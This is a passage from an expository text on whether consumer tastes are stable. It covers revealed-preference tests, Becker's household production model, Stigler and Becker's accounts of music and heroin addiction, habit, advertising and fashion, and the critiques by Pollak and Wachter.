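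*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars 1987) proposes measuring how demanding a test is by its power, the chance that Becker's random consumer violates GARP. The tea and coffee budget lines cross at 3⅓ packets of each. To violate GARP, she must choose less tea than that at the first date and more at the second. Each of these choices has a probability of one third, so a shopper with no preferences would pass eight times out of nine.

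Experimenters can do better by offering many budgets that cross. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated power for two laboratory studies. In one, on sharing money with a partner, 75 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP, compared with 9 per cent of the real subjects. In the other, on gambles, 91 per cent of random choosers violated it, compared with 44 per cent of subjects. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, subtract the share of random choosers who pass from the share of real people who pass. That gives 66 percentage points for the sharing study and 47 for the gambles. The subjects clearly weren't choosing at random, but choices made within one laboratory session provide little evidence about whether tastes last for years.

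Uniform random choice is also a somewhat arbitrary alternative to test against. If people's choices cluster far from where the budgets cross, Bronars's measure will overstate the test's power, so Andreoni and colleagues also draw simulated choices from those that subjects made. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, avoid choosing a particular alternative. They assume that demand responds smoothly to prices and calculate how many observations would detect any consumer who departs from the model by more than a given amount. Applying their bounds requires knowing how sharply demand can respond, which they admit is hard to establish.

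### Becker's consumers without preferences

In his 1962 article "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory", Becker used consumers who choose at random to show that the law of demand does not require preferences. As Peck (2004) notes, he also considered inert consumers, who try to keep buying whatever they bought before. When tea becomes more expensive and coffee cheaper, the inert consumers who can no longer afford their old bundles are those who bought a lot of tea. As a group, they will tend to buy less of it.

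Shoppers choosing at random within the tea and coffee budgets would buy on average 5 packets of tea and 2½ of coffee at the first date, and 2½ of tea and 5 of coffee at the second. These averages satisfy GARP, since each average bundle would have cost £12.50 at the other date's prices. They perfectly fit the fixed utility function of a consumer who always spends half her money on each drink. Yet none of the shoppers has a preference ranking, and about one in nine of them would violate GARP individually.

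Alston and Chalfant report that Australian consumption of beef, lamb, pork and chicken per person from 1970 to 1988 satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). This is consistent with stable tastes, but the evidence is limited because average consumption can satisfy GARP even when individuals' choices do not.

Israel Kirzner objected at the time that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because Becker's consumers still take market prices as given, according to *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009). This may count against the idea that a whole market could run without rational people, but it does not affect the arithmetic of budgets. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, Shalizi (2018) argues that Becker's result undermines the theory it was meant to protect. If the budget constraint alone produces the result, he says, economists have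 no reason to keep the assumption that people maximize, at least until they have independent support for it. He is right about downward-sloping market demand, but GARP requires more than that of each individual's choices, and the laboratory subjects came much closer to satisfying it than random choosers did.

### The smallest taste change that fits

Theorem 2 guarantees that some change in one taste will fit the data, but not that a small one will. Economists can therefore use the smallest change that fits to measure how far the data depart from stable tastes. It is zero when the data are consistent with stable tastes.

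Alston and Chalfant describe how Sakong and Hayes used linear programming to find the smallest taste changes that would reconcile meat consumption with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), assuming that people do not buy less of any meat as they grow richer. American consumption of beef, pork and chicken satisfied GARP without that assumption but showed some violations with it. The assumption about income therefore gave the test content that stable tastes alone did not.

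The answers can be sensitive to such assumptions. Alston and Chalfant applied the method to Australian data for 1977 to 1988, assuming that spending on each meat rises in proportion to total meat spending. The implied tastes shifted towards beef and away from chicken, the opposite of what most people expected. Reducing any one of three large quarterly spikes would have removed or reversed the overall shift towards beef.

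Adams and colleagues minimize the sum of the squared taste shifters, subject to their version of Afriat's inequalities. They set the first date's shifter to zero, so later shifters measure the change in tastes since then, and fix *λ*<sub>1</sub> to set the scale. With *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the tea and coffee example requires *α*<sub>2</sub> to be at least 1 + *λ*<sub>2</sub> and at most 2*λ*<sub>2</sub>, so the smallest possible *α*<sub>2</sub> is 2, with *λ*<sub>2</sub> = 1. On the same scale, the shift in the logarithmic example was 7.5, almost four times this minimum.

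Which shift is smallest depends on the units. Dividing *α*<sub>2</sub> by *λ*<sub>2</sub> converts the shift into money, the extra amount she would pay for a packet of tea. The smallest solution in units of utility equals £2 a packet, which reduces the virtual price of tea to zero. A shift of 11 with *λ*<sub>2</sub> = 10 also fits. It is larger in utility but equals only £1.10 a packet. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the size of *α* has no clear behavioural meaning, and interpret their results as changes in willingness to pay. In their application to British smokers, they conclude that higher tobacco prices alone could not explain the fall in smoking.

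The result is also only a lower bound on how much tastes changed. Gross's consumer reversed her tastes completely, but a small extra purchase would have reduced the measured change to zero. The measured change is always zero when budgets never cross. Adams and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating what each group would have bought with just enough money to afford its previous bundle, so that successive budgets cross.

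A positive minimal taste change does not show that tastes changed. By the virtual price equivalence, it could equally measure a change in an unrecorded price, or the shopper could have made mistakes while her tastes stayed stable. Economists often measure mistakes by Afriat's efficiency index, which is one minus the share of each budget a consumer would have to be wasting for her choices to fit fixed tastes. The tea and coffee shopper scores 0.8, because each time the bundle she passed over was a fifth cheaper. Economists have not agreed on how low a score should count as irrational. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reports that Varian suggested a threshold of 0.95 but admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental. The minimal taste change has no agreed threshold either, so it can count against stable tastes only if an economist has said beforehand how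 large a shift she would still treat as negligible.

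## Explaining apparent taste change by shadow prices

A change in an unrecorded price can explain the same purchases as a change in taste, so an economist who holds tastes fixed has to say where that price comes from and what makes it rise or fall. Stigler and Becker looked for it in household production, because families can get better or worse at making the commodities they want.

### The household as a small factory

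Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, complained that economists usually took the cost of a play or a piece of meat to be its market price. Watching a play and eating dinner also take time, much of which people could have spent earning money. He proposed treating the household as a "small factory" that combines goods and time into commodities, such as seeing a play or sleeping.

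The household maximizes a utility function *U*(*Z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z<sub>m</sub>*), in which each *Z* is the amount of one commodity. It produces each commodity from market goods *x<sub>i</sub>* and time *t<sub>i</sub>*, with the help of its skill and training *S*:

*Z<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *t<sub>i</sub>*, *S*).

Suppose a woman who can earn £12 an hour wants dinner. A stew takes £4 of ingredients and an hour of cooking, so it costs her £16. A ready meal costs £9 and takes a quarter of an hour, so it costs her £12. Her neighbour can earn only £4 an hour. For him the stew costs £8 and the ready meal £10. If both want the cheapest dinner, she buys the ready meal and he cooks the stew, although they have the same tastes.

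If doubling all the inputs doubles the output, the shadow price of dinner equals the goods needed per unit times their prices, plus the hours needed per unit times the wage. It can therefore change when the wage or the price of ingredients changes, or when the cook learns to work faster.

Because time has a price, the household's budget has to include it. There are 168 hours in a week, so if the woman also receives £84 from savings, her full income is 168 × £12 + £84 = £2,100. This is what she would have if she spent every hour at work. If she works 40 hours, she has £564 to spend on goods and has in effect spent the other £1,536 on her own time. With a wage *w*, total time *T*, other income *V* and shadow prices *π<sub>i</sub>*, her constraint is

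*π*<sub>1</sub>*Z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *π<sub>m</sub>Z<sub>m</sub>* = *wT* + *V*.

Kelvin Lancaster developed a similar idea in "A New Approach to Consumer Theory" (1966), in which people want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. Heckman (2014), in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker*, explains that one good can supply several characteristics in Lancaster's model, whereas Becker assigned each good to a single commodity and so ruled out joint production. Heckman sees Becker's contribution less in the formal framework than in the range of behaviour he used it to interpret. Michael (1972), in *Human Capital and Consumption*, worked out how skill affects a household's costs. Stigler and Becker referred their readers to Michael and Becker (1973), *On the new theory of consumer behavior*, for an exposition of the theory.

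Becker was already using the model in 1965 to explain apparent differences in taste. Americans had a reputation for wasting food and being careful with time, which observers attributed to national temperament. He suggested that time was more expensive relative to goods in America than elsewhere, so Americans grilled steaks while people in other countries made stews. Unemployed people fish and watch television more partly because an hour costs them less in lost earnings.

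An economist could tell either of these stories after the fact. But the model also implies that the source of a household's income should affect what it buys. If two households have the same total income, but one earns it and the other receives it from property, the first should buy more goods that save time. The idea of national temperament gives no reason to expect this difference. Becker thought economists could check the prediction with existing data on household budgets, though he acknowledged that there had been little systematic testing of the theory.

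### Learning to appreciate music

Where Marshall thought that a music lover's tastes changed, Stigler and Becker kept them fixed and let his skill grow. His utility depends on music appreciation *M* and on other commodities *Z*. At age *j* he produces appreciation from the time he gives to music and from his stock of consumption capital, the skill he has built up by listening:

*M<sub>j</sub>* = *M*(*t<sub>j</sub>*, *S<sub>j</sub>*)

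*S<sub>j</sub>* = *h*(*M*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, *M*<sub>*j*−2</sub>, …, *E<sub>j</sub>*).

In the second equation, his present capital depends on his past appreciation and on his education and other training, *E<sub>j</sub>*. Stigler and Becker call the addiction beneficial if past appreciation adds to this capital. At each age he divides his resources so that the ratio of the marginal utilities of *M* and *Z* equals the ratio of their shadow prices. The function *U* never changes, so only a change in prices or full income can change how much appreciation he chooses.

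The simplest production function with these properties is *M* = *S* × *t*, where appreciation equals skill times hours. If he can earn £12 an hour and his skill is 1, an hour yields one unit of appreciation, which costs him £12. If years of listening double his skill, the same hour yields two units, so each costs £6. Michael states more generally that if skill raises productivity by 3 per cent, it lowers the price of the commodity by 3 per cent.

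How he responds depends on the elasticity of his demand for appreciation, which is roughly the percentage rise in the quantity he wants when its price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 at every price and he began by listening for 4 hours a week. When the price halves, he wants 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.83, times as much appreciation. Each hour is now twice as productive, so he needs only 1.41 times as many hours, or about 5 hours 40 minutes a week. He seems to an observer to have developed a taste for music.

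With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price multiplies his music appreciation by only 1.41. Each unit now takes him half as long to produce, so his hours fall to 0.71 of their old level, or about 2 hours 50 minutes. In general, his hours are proportional to *S*<sup>*ε*−1</sup>, where *ε* is the elasticity. They rise with skill if *ε* is greater than 1, fall if it is less, and stay the same if it is 1.

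In Stigler and Becker's model, a music addict's listening time is more likely to grow with exposure if he is more sensitive to the price of appreciation. They expected this result to surprise many readers, because one might suppose that an addict listens regardless of price. A theory that exposure strengthens the taste for music gives no reason to expect this link, or to expect appreciation and listening time to move in opposite directions.

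Stigler and Becker also describe the change as a rise in the marginal utility of an hour of music, which shows how close their account is to Marshall's. A utility function defined over hours rather than appreciation would shift as the listener gained skill. His tastes count as stable only if we treat appreciation as the thing he wants, and nobody can observe appreciation directly.

### Listening as an investment

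The arithmetic so far leaves out a reason to listen while young. An hour of music today also adds to the stock of skill, and so reduces the time needed to produce appreciation later. Stigler and Becker subtract the value of that saving from the cost of appreciation:

*π<sub>j</sub>* = *w* / *MP<sub>j</sub>* − *A<sub>j</sub>*.

*MP<sub>j</sub>* is the extra appreciation from another hour at age *j*, and *A<sub>j</sub>* is the present value of the future time it saves. In the simple example, *MP<sub>j</sub>* is *S<sub>j</sub>*. Suppose that at 20 a unit of appreciation costs £12 of time but will save £3 of time later, so its shadow price is £9. At 40, with twice the skill, the figures might be £6 and £2, which makes the price £4. Near the end of life, little time is left to use the skill, so *A<sub>j</sub>* approaches zero and the price rises back towards £6 even if the skill is intact.

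The investment term implies that young people listen more than their present skill alone would justify, because some of their listening is training. Older people have less reason to maintain their skill, so it may decay, and if their demand is elastic, they would then spend fewer hours listening. Stigler and Becker concluded that addiction to music may appear stronger in the young than in the old. They also suggested that education makes exposure more productive, which would explain why educated people consume more "good" music, jokingly defined as the music that educated people like.

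The example shows that the price of appreciation does not have to fall throughout life, because growing skill lowers it while the shrinking investment term raises it. Stigler and Becker argued that the effect of skill should dominate at young ages, and they provisionally assumed that the price continues to fall at later ages. They did not report any data on listening. The model yields definite predictions once someone specifies how quickly skill accumulates and decays, but without those rates it fits a wide range of listening histories.

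Stigler and Becker's formula discounts future savings at the market rate of interest, because money available now can earn interest. Economists often also assume that people are impatient, meaning they care less about future satisfaction simply because it is in the future. Stigler and Becker said in a footnote that if preferences are stable, this second discount should be zero. To them, saying that people's taste for consumption in 1984 strengthens as 1984 approaches was another appeal to changing tastes.

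### Heroin in reverse

A harmful addiction has the same structure, except that past consumption reduces the stock of capital instead of adding to it. In Stigler and Becker's example, people use heroin to produce a commodity called "euphoria", and each experience of euphoria depletes their "euphoric capital", so the next dose yields less.

Suppose a dose of heroin costs £10 and at first yields one unit of euphoria, and a user takes 4 doses a week. If exposure halves his capital, a dose yields only half a unit, so the price of a unit of euphoria doubles to £20. If his demand for euphoria has an elasticity of 0.5, he cuts his weekly consumption of it from 4 units to 2.83, or 0.71 of its old level. But he now needs two doses for each unit, so his heroin use rises to 5.66 doses a week, 1.41 times as many as before.

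If his elasticity were 1.5, the same doubling of the price would cut his euphoria to 0.35 of its old level and his heroin consumption to 0.71, so he would take less of the drug as his tolerance grew.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital doubles: music appreciation | × 1.41 | × 2.83 |
| Capital doubles: hours of listening | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |
| Capital halves: euphoria | × 0.71 | × 0.35 |
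| Capital halves: heroin used | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |

Stigler and Becker argued that inelastic demand causes addiction, reversing the usual explanation that addicts are insensitive to price because they are addicted. A growing use of heroin, they wrote, is "the result of an inelastic demand for heroin, not, as commonly argued, the cause". A user with an elasticity of 0.5 increases his dose because he is unwilling to give up much euphoria when its shadow price rises, whereas a user with an elasticity of 1.5 is willing to give it up, so his use never escalates.

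This follows from the model, but the direction of causation comes from the assumption of fixed tastes. The elasticity depends on the utility function and the user's circumstances, and in the model heroin cannot change that function. The model therefore rules out by assumption the possibility that taking heroin makes a person care less about everything else, and so less about heroin's price. Deciding between the two accounts requires data on how price-sensitive people were before they became heavy users. If people who later became heavy users were no less price-sensitive at the start than others, that would count against Stigler and Becker's explanation.

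Stigler and Becker proposed classifying addictions by the elasticity of demand. If someone's use of a good grows with exposure, the addiction is probably beneficial if her demand is elastic and harmful if it is inelastic. They thought economists could estimate the elasticity from how far purchases of the inputs fall when their price rises, provided that production has constant returns and that present and future prices rise by the same percentage. A police raid that made heroin scarce for a week would not meet the second condition.

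An economist who uses the elasticity of demand to infer whether capital rose or fell has classified the addiction but has not tested the theory. To test it, she needs independent evidence about the capital, such as how much effect the same dose has on a new user and on an experienced one. It would count against the theory if people's use of something grew with exposure even though their demand was inelastic and they were plainly getting better at enjoying it. The claim that exposure changes tastes would not rule out that combination.

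The elasticity also matters for policy. If taxing heroin or imprisoning dealers doubled its price, a user with an elasticity of 0.5 would still consume 71% as much as before and would spend 41% more on it. Stigler and Becker concluded that such measures mainly take money from addicts if the good is harmfully addictive, and mainly reduce consumption if it is beneficially addictive.

Looking ahead raises the shadow price of heroin, whereas it lowers that of music. Each unit of euphoria makes later units more expensive, and this future cost adds to its present price. People who anticipate it will use less when young, and some will never start. Stigler and Becker drew the uncomfortable conclusion that somebody who uses heroin after accurately foreseeing the consequences is better off than if others had prevented him. They called heroin use "harmful" only in the sense that it depletes the capital,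 and expressly did not mean that it is unwise. Their conclusion depends heavily on the user's foresight, which they assumed rather than investigated. Becker and Kevin Murphy made foresight central to their 1988 theory of rational addiction, which economists have tested much more extensively than the earlier account.

### Habit and the cost of looking around

John Stuart Mill held that custom and inherited maxims strongly influence rulers, sometimes against their own interests. Stigler and Becker replied that stable behaviour in a stable environment is no evidence for custom, since self-interest would produce it too. Cases where prices change and people carry on as before are harder for them. They explain these by arguing that finding out about alternatives takes resources, so a person who wants the best price should not search for it every time.

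Take a shopper who buys the same item regularly. Searching for the cheapest seller costs her *C*, and she finds a price *p*. If she then keeps going back to that seller, the price she pays rises at a rate *δ* per purchase, because her information is getting out of date. If she makes *r* purchases between searches, her average cost per purchase is roughly

*p* + *pδr*/2 + *C*/*r*.

The middle term is what she loses by not looking for a better price, and the last is the cost of a search spread over *r* purchases. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

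*r* = √(2*C* / (*δp*)).

If a search costs £10, the item costs £20, and the price drifts up by 1 per cent per purchase, a shopper should search once every ten purchases. The drift and the searching then each add about £1 per purchase, for a total of about £22, compared with £30 if she searched every time. For the nine purchases between searches, she appears to be buying out of habit and may well pass a cheaper shop on the way.

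A taste for the familiar would explain her loyalty, but not how long it lasts. The formula implies that she should search half as often if searching becomes four times as expensive, and twice as often if prices drift four times as fast. Other things equal, people should also stay loyal longer when buying cheap things than expensive ones, because the same percentage saving is worth less. These predictions are easier to check than the ones about euphoria, because a researcher can observe prices and ask people how long they searched.

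The explanation has limits. If the shopper can see a lower price in the window next door and expects it to last, she has no search cost and should switch. If she doesn't, a defender of fixed tastes has to find another cost that explains why. The formula also assumes that she can work out how often to search without effort. As Jacobs describes, John Conlisk saw an infinite regress in such arguments, because if thinking is costly, so is thinking about how much to think.

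Stigler and Becker apply similar reasoning to the old and the young. When economic development permanently changes a society, young people usually adapt more, and observers often say that the new way of life has seduced them. Stigler and Becker argue that both generations may have the same tastes, but older people have more skills suited to the previous environment and fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ones. If so, older people should adapt readily to a change that takes little learning and brings immediate benefits, which the seduction explanation does not imply. A temporary change should have little effect on either group, since rebuilding one's skills for a few months is seldom worthwhile.

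### Advertising as a change in price

John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the central function of advertising is to create desires that did not exist before. Stigler and Becker thought it neither necessary nor useful to say so. In their model a household uses *x* units of a firm's product to make a commodity *Z*, and the amount it believes it gets depends on the advertising *A* it has seen:

*Z* = *g*(*A*) *x*,  so that  *π<sub>Z</sub>* = *p<sub>x</sub>* / *g*(*A*).

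Suppose people buy a £100 coat because they believe it provides 10 units of prestige, so that prestige costs them £10 a unit. If an advertising campaign convinces them that the coat provides 12½ units, the price of prestige falls to £8 a unit, and they buy more coats although their taste for prestige has not changed. If other goods supply prestige at £10 a unit, the firm can instead raise the price of the coat to £125. The belief need not be true, since Stigler and Becker allow the knowledge that advertising produces to be "real or fancied".

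Stigler and Becker insisted that this was more than a change of language, and derived an unusual result about which firms advertise. In the textbook account, a perfectly competitive firm has no reason to advertise, since consumers know that its product is the same as everyone else's. In their account, a firm may be the only maker of a particular piece of jewellery while competing with cars, furs and elaborate parties in the market for prestige. It can gain from advertising even though it has no influence on the price of prestige.

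A firm gains more from advertising when it faces stiffer competition. When advertising persuades people that each coat yields more prestige, they have more prestige altogether, so they will pay less for another unit of it. If *e* is the elasticity of demand for the firm's commodity, the firm keeps a fraction 1 − 1/*e* of the gain it would have made had the price of prestige stayed the same. That fraction is half when *e* is 2, four fifths when *e* is 5, and all of the gain when competition is perfect. The view that advertising manufactures desires gives no particular reason to expect firms to advertise more as their customers gain more substitutes.

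Stigler and Becker gave the main qualification themselves. Their result assumes that a firm facing many competitors can make its product seem different as easily as a firm facing few, and it may not hold if close competition makes this harder. Because the model counts a mistaken belief as productivity, a researcher who looks only at sales can't tell whether a campaign changed what people think the coat does for them or how much they care about it. She would have to ask them what they believe, or see whether demand falls once they have worn the coat and learned what it does.

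Becker later changed his account of advertising. According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, he and Murphy treated advertisements as goods in their own right that complement the product, each making the other more enjoyable. This account fits campaigns for Coca-Cola or Levi's, which tell people little they don't already know. It also fits psychologists' finding that people paid more attention to advertisements for their chosen car after buying it, when the information was less useful to them. Both accounts keep tastes fixed, so Becker could replace the first with the second without reconsidering that assumption.

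### Fashion and social distinction

Stigler and Becker suggested that a stable desire for social distinction could explain changes in fashion, which seem to show that tastes are fickle. In their account, people buy fashionable goods, as they once bought ouija boards and bustles, to produce distinction by showing that they are quick to recognise what others will soon approve. The goods that show this change all the time, so people keep buying different things even if their tastes stay the same.

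They write a person's distinction as *R* = *D* + *h*, where *D* comes from her social environment and *h* from her own efforts. Suppose *D* is 80 and *h* is 20, and a pay rise leads her to want 10 per cent more distinction. Her environment has not changed, so to get from 100 to 110 she must raise her own contribution from 20 to 30, an increase of half. An ordinary demand for distinction can therefore make fashion a luxury on which people spend much more as they grow richer.

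If everyone's pay rises, other people spend more on distinction too, which lowers her own distinction. Suppose *D* falls to 75. Even if she settles for a total of 108, she has to contribute 33. So a general rise in incomes should increase her spending on fashion more than a rise in her income alone would. Stigler and Becker inferred that people in rich countries should give more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if tastes are the same in both. If tastes merely drifted, we would have no reason to expect one person's spending on clothes to depend on her neighbours' pay.

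The model also implies that some goods are more subject to fashion than others. People can't gain distinction from goods that others never see, such as the pistons in a car, and keeping up with fashion in durable goods is expensive. So there should be more fashion in clothes than in furniture, and more in furniture than in houses. Keeping up with new books takes time rather than money, so Stigler and Becker expected the spouse with the lower market wage to be better read.

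Stigler and Becker called their remarks on fashion tentative and admitted that explaining the purchase of new things by a commodity called "style" sounds somewhat circular. They replied that runners on a track also go round in circles, since the point is to compete, not to arrive anywhere. This is a fair defence of the motive, but it doesn't help predict which novelty will catch on. The model would have fitted equally well if the bustle had stayed in fashion for another ten years.

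## When shadow prices cannot be separated from tastes

A fall in the shadow price of music can explain why someone listens more only if his taste for music did not cause the fall. In 1975, two years before Stigler and Becker's paper, Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter worked out the conditions under which a household's shadow prices are independent of its tastes, and found that they are strict. They also argued that some of Becker's commodities were not products of the household.

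### When tastes leave shadow prices alone

Pollak and Wachter's theorem requires household production to have constant returns to scale, so that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. It also requires that there be no joint production, which means that each hour and each purchased good contributes to one commodity and yields nothing else the household cares about. Bergstrom (1995) states in *A Survey of Theories of the Family* that under these conditions shadow prices depend on technology, wages and the prices of goods, and not on the quantities the household chooses.

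The proof is short. Let *c<sub>i</sub>* be the lowest cost of producing one unit of commodity *i* at given wages and goods prices. With constant returns, a household that wants *Z<sub>i</sub>* units can scale up the cheapest recipe, at a cost of *c<sub>i</sub>Z<sub>i</sub>*. It can't do better, because scaling down a cheaper way of making *Z<sub>i</sub>* units would give a cheaper way of making one. Without joint production, the costs of the different commodities simply add up:

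*C* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*Z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c<sub>m</sub>Z<sub>m</sub>*.

The shadow price of commodity *i* is therefore *c<sub>i</sub>*, the amount that one more unit adds to the total. It does not depend on the utility function or the quantities, so households with the same wages, goods prices and technology face the same shadow prices even if their tastes are very different.

Pollak (1999), in *Notes on time use*, also states the converse, that shadow prices also depend on preferences unless both conditions hold. Strictly, this requires further assumptions. If shadow prices never vary with quantities, and producing nothing costs nothing, total cost must have the form above. If total cost has that form at every set of wages and goods prices, and households can mix recipes and throw away surplus inputs, the technology must have constant returns and no joint production. At a single set of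 prices, a different technology might have costs of that form by coincidence.

Without constant returns, a person's tastes can affect the shadow price they face. Suppose each portion of stew needs £4 of ingredients, but a pot takes an hour to cook whether it holds one portion or four. For a woman who earns £12 an hour and wants one portion, the stew costs £16, counting her time at her wage. Her neighbour has the same wage but loves stew and makes four portions, which cost him £28, or £7 each. His stew is cheaper per portion because he eats more of it, so an economist who explained his eating more by the lower price would have cause and effect backwards.

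### Cooking for pleasure

Joint production is harder to avoid, because people care how they spend their time. In Pollak and Wachter's example, a household wants a home-cooked meal and a clean house. If it pays somebody to do the work, it produces only those two commodities. If a member of the household does the work and prefers one task to the other, the time spent on each becomes a further commodity. F. Thomas Juster and Frank Stafford called the enjoyment of an activity itself a "process benefit", which is negative for someone who hates the activity.

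The woman in the earlier example can have a home-made stew for £16 or a ready meal for £12. She likes an hour of cooking exactly as much as an hour at work, so she buys the ready meal. Her brother has the same wage, kitchen and appetite, but he would pay £6 for the pleasure of an hour's cooking. If heating a ready meal gives him no pleasure, it costs him £12 too, but the stew's net cost is only £10, so he cooks.

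In general, if a meal needs goods costing *p* and an hour of time, its net shadow price is

*π* = *p* + *w* − *b*/*λ*,

where *w* is the wage, *b* is the marginal utility of an hour's cooking and *λ* is the marginal utility of income. The last term comes from the utility function. It has the same form as the taste term in a virtual price, so explaining the brother's cooking by the low price of his stew just restates that he likes to cook. The price may also depend on how much he cooks. If the tenth hour in a week is no longer any fun, the tenth stew costs him £16.

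Pollak and Wachter warned that an "unwary economist" would treat such price differences as causes, when they reflect "differences in tastes, not differences in opportunities." An economist could ask the brother how much he enjoys cooking and correct the price, but that would mean measuring a taste. Pollak argues that joint production is pervasive and notes that shadow prices, though prominent in Becker's theory, have played an insignificant part in empirical work. He and Wachter recommended that economists instead study directly how demand for goods and leisure responds to wages and market prices.

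Stigler and Becker's own account of addiction involves joint production, because an hour of music yields both appreciation now and skill for later. They acknowledge in a footnote that their analysis is in some ways a special case of Michael Grossman's work on joint production. The value of the skill depends on how much the listener expects to use it. The £9 shadow price in the earlier example subtracted £3 for future savings. An equally skilled listener who cares less about music and plans to enjoy half as much of it would save only about £1.50, so his shadow price would be about £10.50.

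Stigler and Becker can reply that everyone has the same tastes, so no such pair of listeners exists. The reply is consistent, but then they cannot use a difference in shadow prices as evidence that tastes are the same, because a difference in tastes would have produced it too.

### Commodities that are only utilities

Even when a household's technology meets both conditions, a researcher still has to be able to tell what the household is producing. Pollak and Wachter objected that some of the things economists call commodities are really utilities, and that economists who treat these utilities as output "confound tastes with technology".

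Suppose the shopper who bought tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday at the same prices wants "refreshment". On Monday a packet of tea yields two units of it and a packet of coffee one, and on Tuesday the yields are reversed. She wants as much refreshment as possible on both days, so her tastes are stable. If another shopper does the opposite, he also wants refreshment but has a different technology. An economist can redescribe any difference or change in taste as a difference or change in technology. The assumption of fixed and identical tastes then holds for everybody and rules nothing out, which is the charge of emptiness restated in terms of production.

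The shadow price of euphoria is almost impossible to separate from tastes. If *h* is a heroin user's euphoric capital and *x* is the number of doses he takes, he produces *hx* units of euphoria and has a fixed utility function *U*(*hx*, *z*), where *z* is everything else he consumes. But, as with hours of music, we could equally define *V<sub>h</sub>*(*x*, *z*) = *U*(*hx*, *z*) and say that his preferences over heroin itself shift as *h* falls. Both descriptions imply the same purchases at every price and income. Someone who favors the first has to measure *h* by something other than purchases, such as drug tolerance.

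The appeal to "style" is weaker because Stigler and Becker suggest no way to measure how much style a garment provides. They do make one testable claim, that people will not intentionally seek style through less functional goods. But their own example of the bustle, a frame or pad that pushed out the back of a skirt, does not support it. A researcher could measure style by asking strangers to rate people's clothes, then check whether ratings rose for those who bought the new fashion. She would still need to show that tastes for the resulting distinction were the same.

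An unobserved commodity can nevertheless have testable implications. Bergstrom describes a result that Richard Muth published in 1966. If people use two goods to make one commodity and for nothing else, and production has constant returns, demand for the two goods must rise by the same percentage when income rises. Suppose a household uses flour and yeast only to bake bread. At unchanged prices, including the price of its time, it has no reason to change the recipe, so if it wants 20 per cent more bread it buys 20 per cent more of each. Economists can test this using the household's purchases, without knowing how much bread it bakes. However, this tests the grouping of goods and the returns to scale, not the stability of tastes, because a household that suddenly took a liking to bread would also buy flour and yeast in the old proportions.

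Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, concludes that for explaining behaviour it is "mere semantics" whether economists attribute differences to unobserved technology or unobserved tastes, but that the choice can matter for judging whether a policy makes people better off. Suppose free concerts lead schoolchildren to listen to more music as adults. If the concerts made them more skilful listeners without changing their tastes, they are better off because they can get the same appreciation in less time. If the concerts changed their tastes, they may rank the two lives differently under their old and new preferences, and the extra listening does not show whether they are better off.

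### The same tastes for heroin and Mozart

Tyler Cowen's 1989 critique of Stigler and Becker is titled *Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?* The claim that tastes are identical raises a difficulty that a theory of one person's learning does not resolve. Gene Callahan, in an article for the Mises Institute, illustrates it with Stigler and Becker's two kinds of addict. If heroin users and music lovers have the same tastes, he asks, why don't the heroin users, whose returns keep falling, switch to music, where returns keep rising? And if heroin is still the better choice, why don't the music lovers take it up?

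This is consistent, because a rising return can still be lower than a falling one. A heroin user who has never learned to listen may get so little from Schubert that heroin still gives him more satisfaction for the same time and money, while a trained musician with the same tastes may get more from Schubert. But the explanation depends on the two having started with different capital or faced different prices. Stigler and Becker allow for such differences when they let education affect musical skill, and an economist could check whether future music lovers had more lessons as children. But if she infers the lessons from the later love of music, then, as Callahan objects, she has merely replaced one unobservable (taste) with another (consumption capital).

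In their conclusion, Stigler and Becker claim only to have "partly translated" unstable tastes into variables in household production functions. The translation adds content only if the new variables are easier to check than the tastes they replace.

### Becker's extended utility function

Becker later made the argument differently. According to Russell Dabbs, Becker conceded that the 1977 approach was unsatisfactory because tastes were too important to ignore. His 1996 book *Accounting for Tastes* reprints the 1977 paper, but its new theory puts experience and social pressure directly into the utility function instead of having them change the cost of commodities.

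Altman (2018), in *Extending the theoretical lenses of behavioral economics through the sociological prisms*, sets out the two stocks on which the theory depends. Personal capital, *P*, consists of past consumption and other experiences that affect a person's present and future utility. Social capital, *S*, represents the influence of past actions by her peers and others in her network, and she has less control over it. Some of each stock wears off every year, and new experiences add to what remains. Her utility is then

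*U*(*x*, *y*, *P*, *S*),

where *x* and *y* are goods. The extended function *U* stays fixed, but her ranking of combinations of *x* and *y* changes whenever *P* or *S* does.

For instance, let a tea drinker's utility be *P* ln *x* + ln *y*, where *x* is tea and *y* is coffee, and leave social capital aside. She maximizes it by spending a fraction *P*/(1 + *P*) of her money on tea. With £12 a week and *P* equal to 1, she spends £6 on tea. If years of tea drinking raise *P* to 3, she spends £9 at the same prices and income. In ordinary language her taste for tea has grown, and the later Becker could agree, because he treats only the rule by which tea, coffee and experience determine her utility as unchanging.

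This explains why readers describe the later theory differently. Pollak says that Becker came to reject stable preferences, which fits a person's ranking of goods. Altman says that Becker kept a core of "metapreferences" common to everyone, which fits the extended function.

The claim that an extended utility function is fixed has no content on its own, because if *P* may be anything, the function can fit any choices, as in Hodgson's restaurant example. The theory has content only because Becker limits what can change the stocks of capital. Personal capital must come from the person's own experience, social capital must come from the people around her, and both must fade at some rate. If someone who had never drunk tea and knew no tea drinkers suddenly took to it, with no change in prices or income, that would count against the theory. Becker also assumes that people consider how today's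 choices will affect their future capital.

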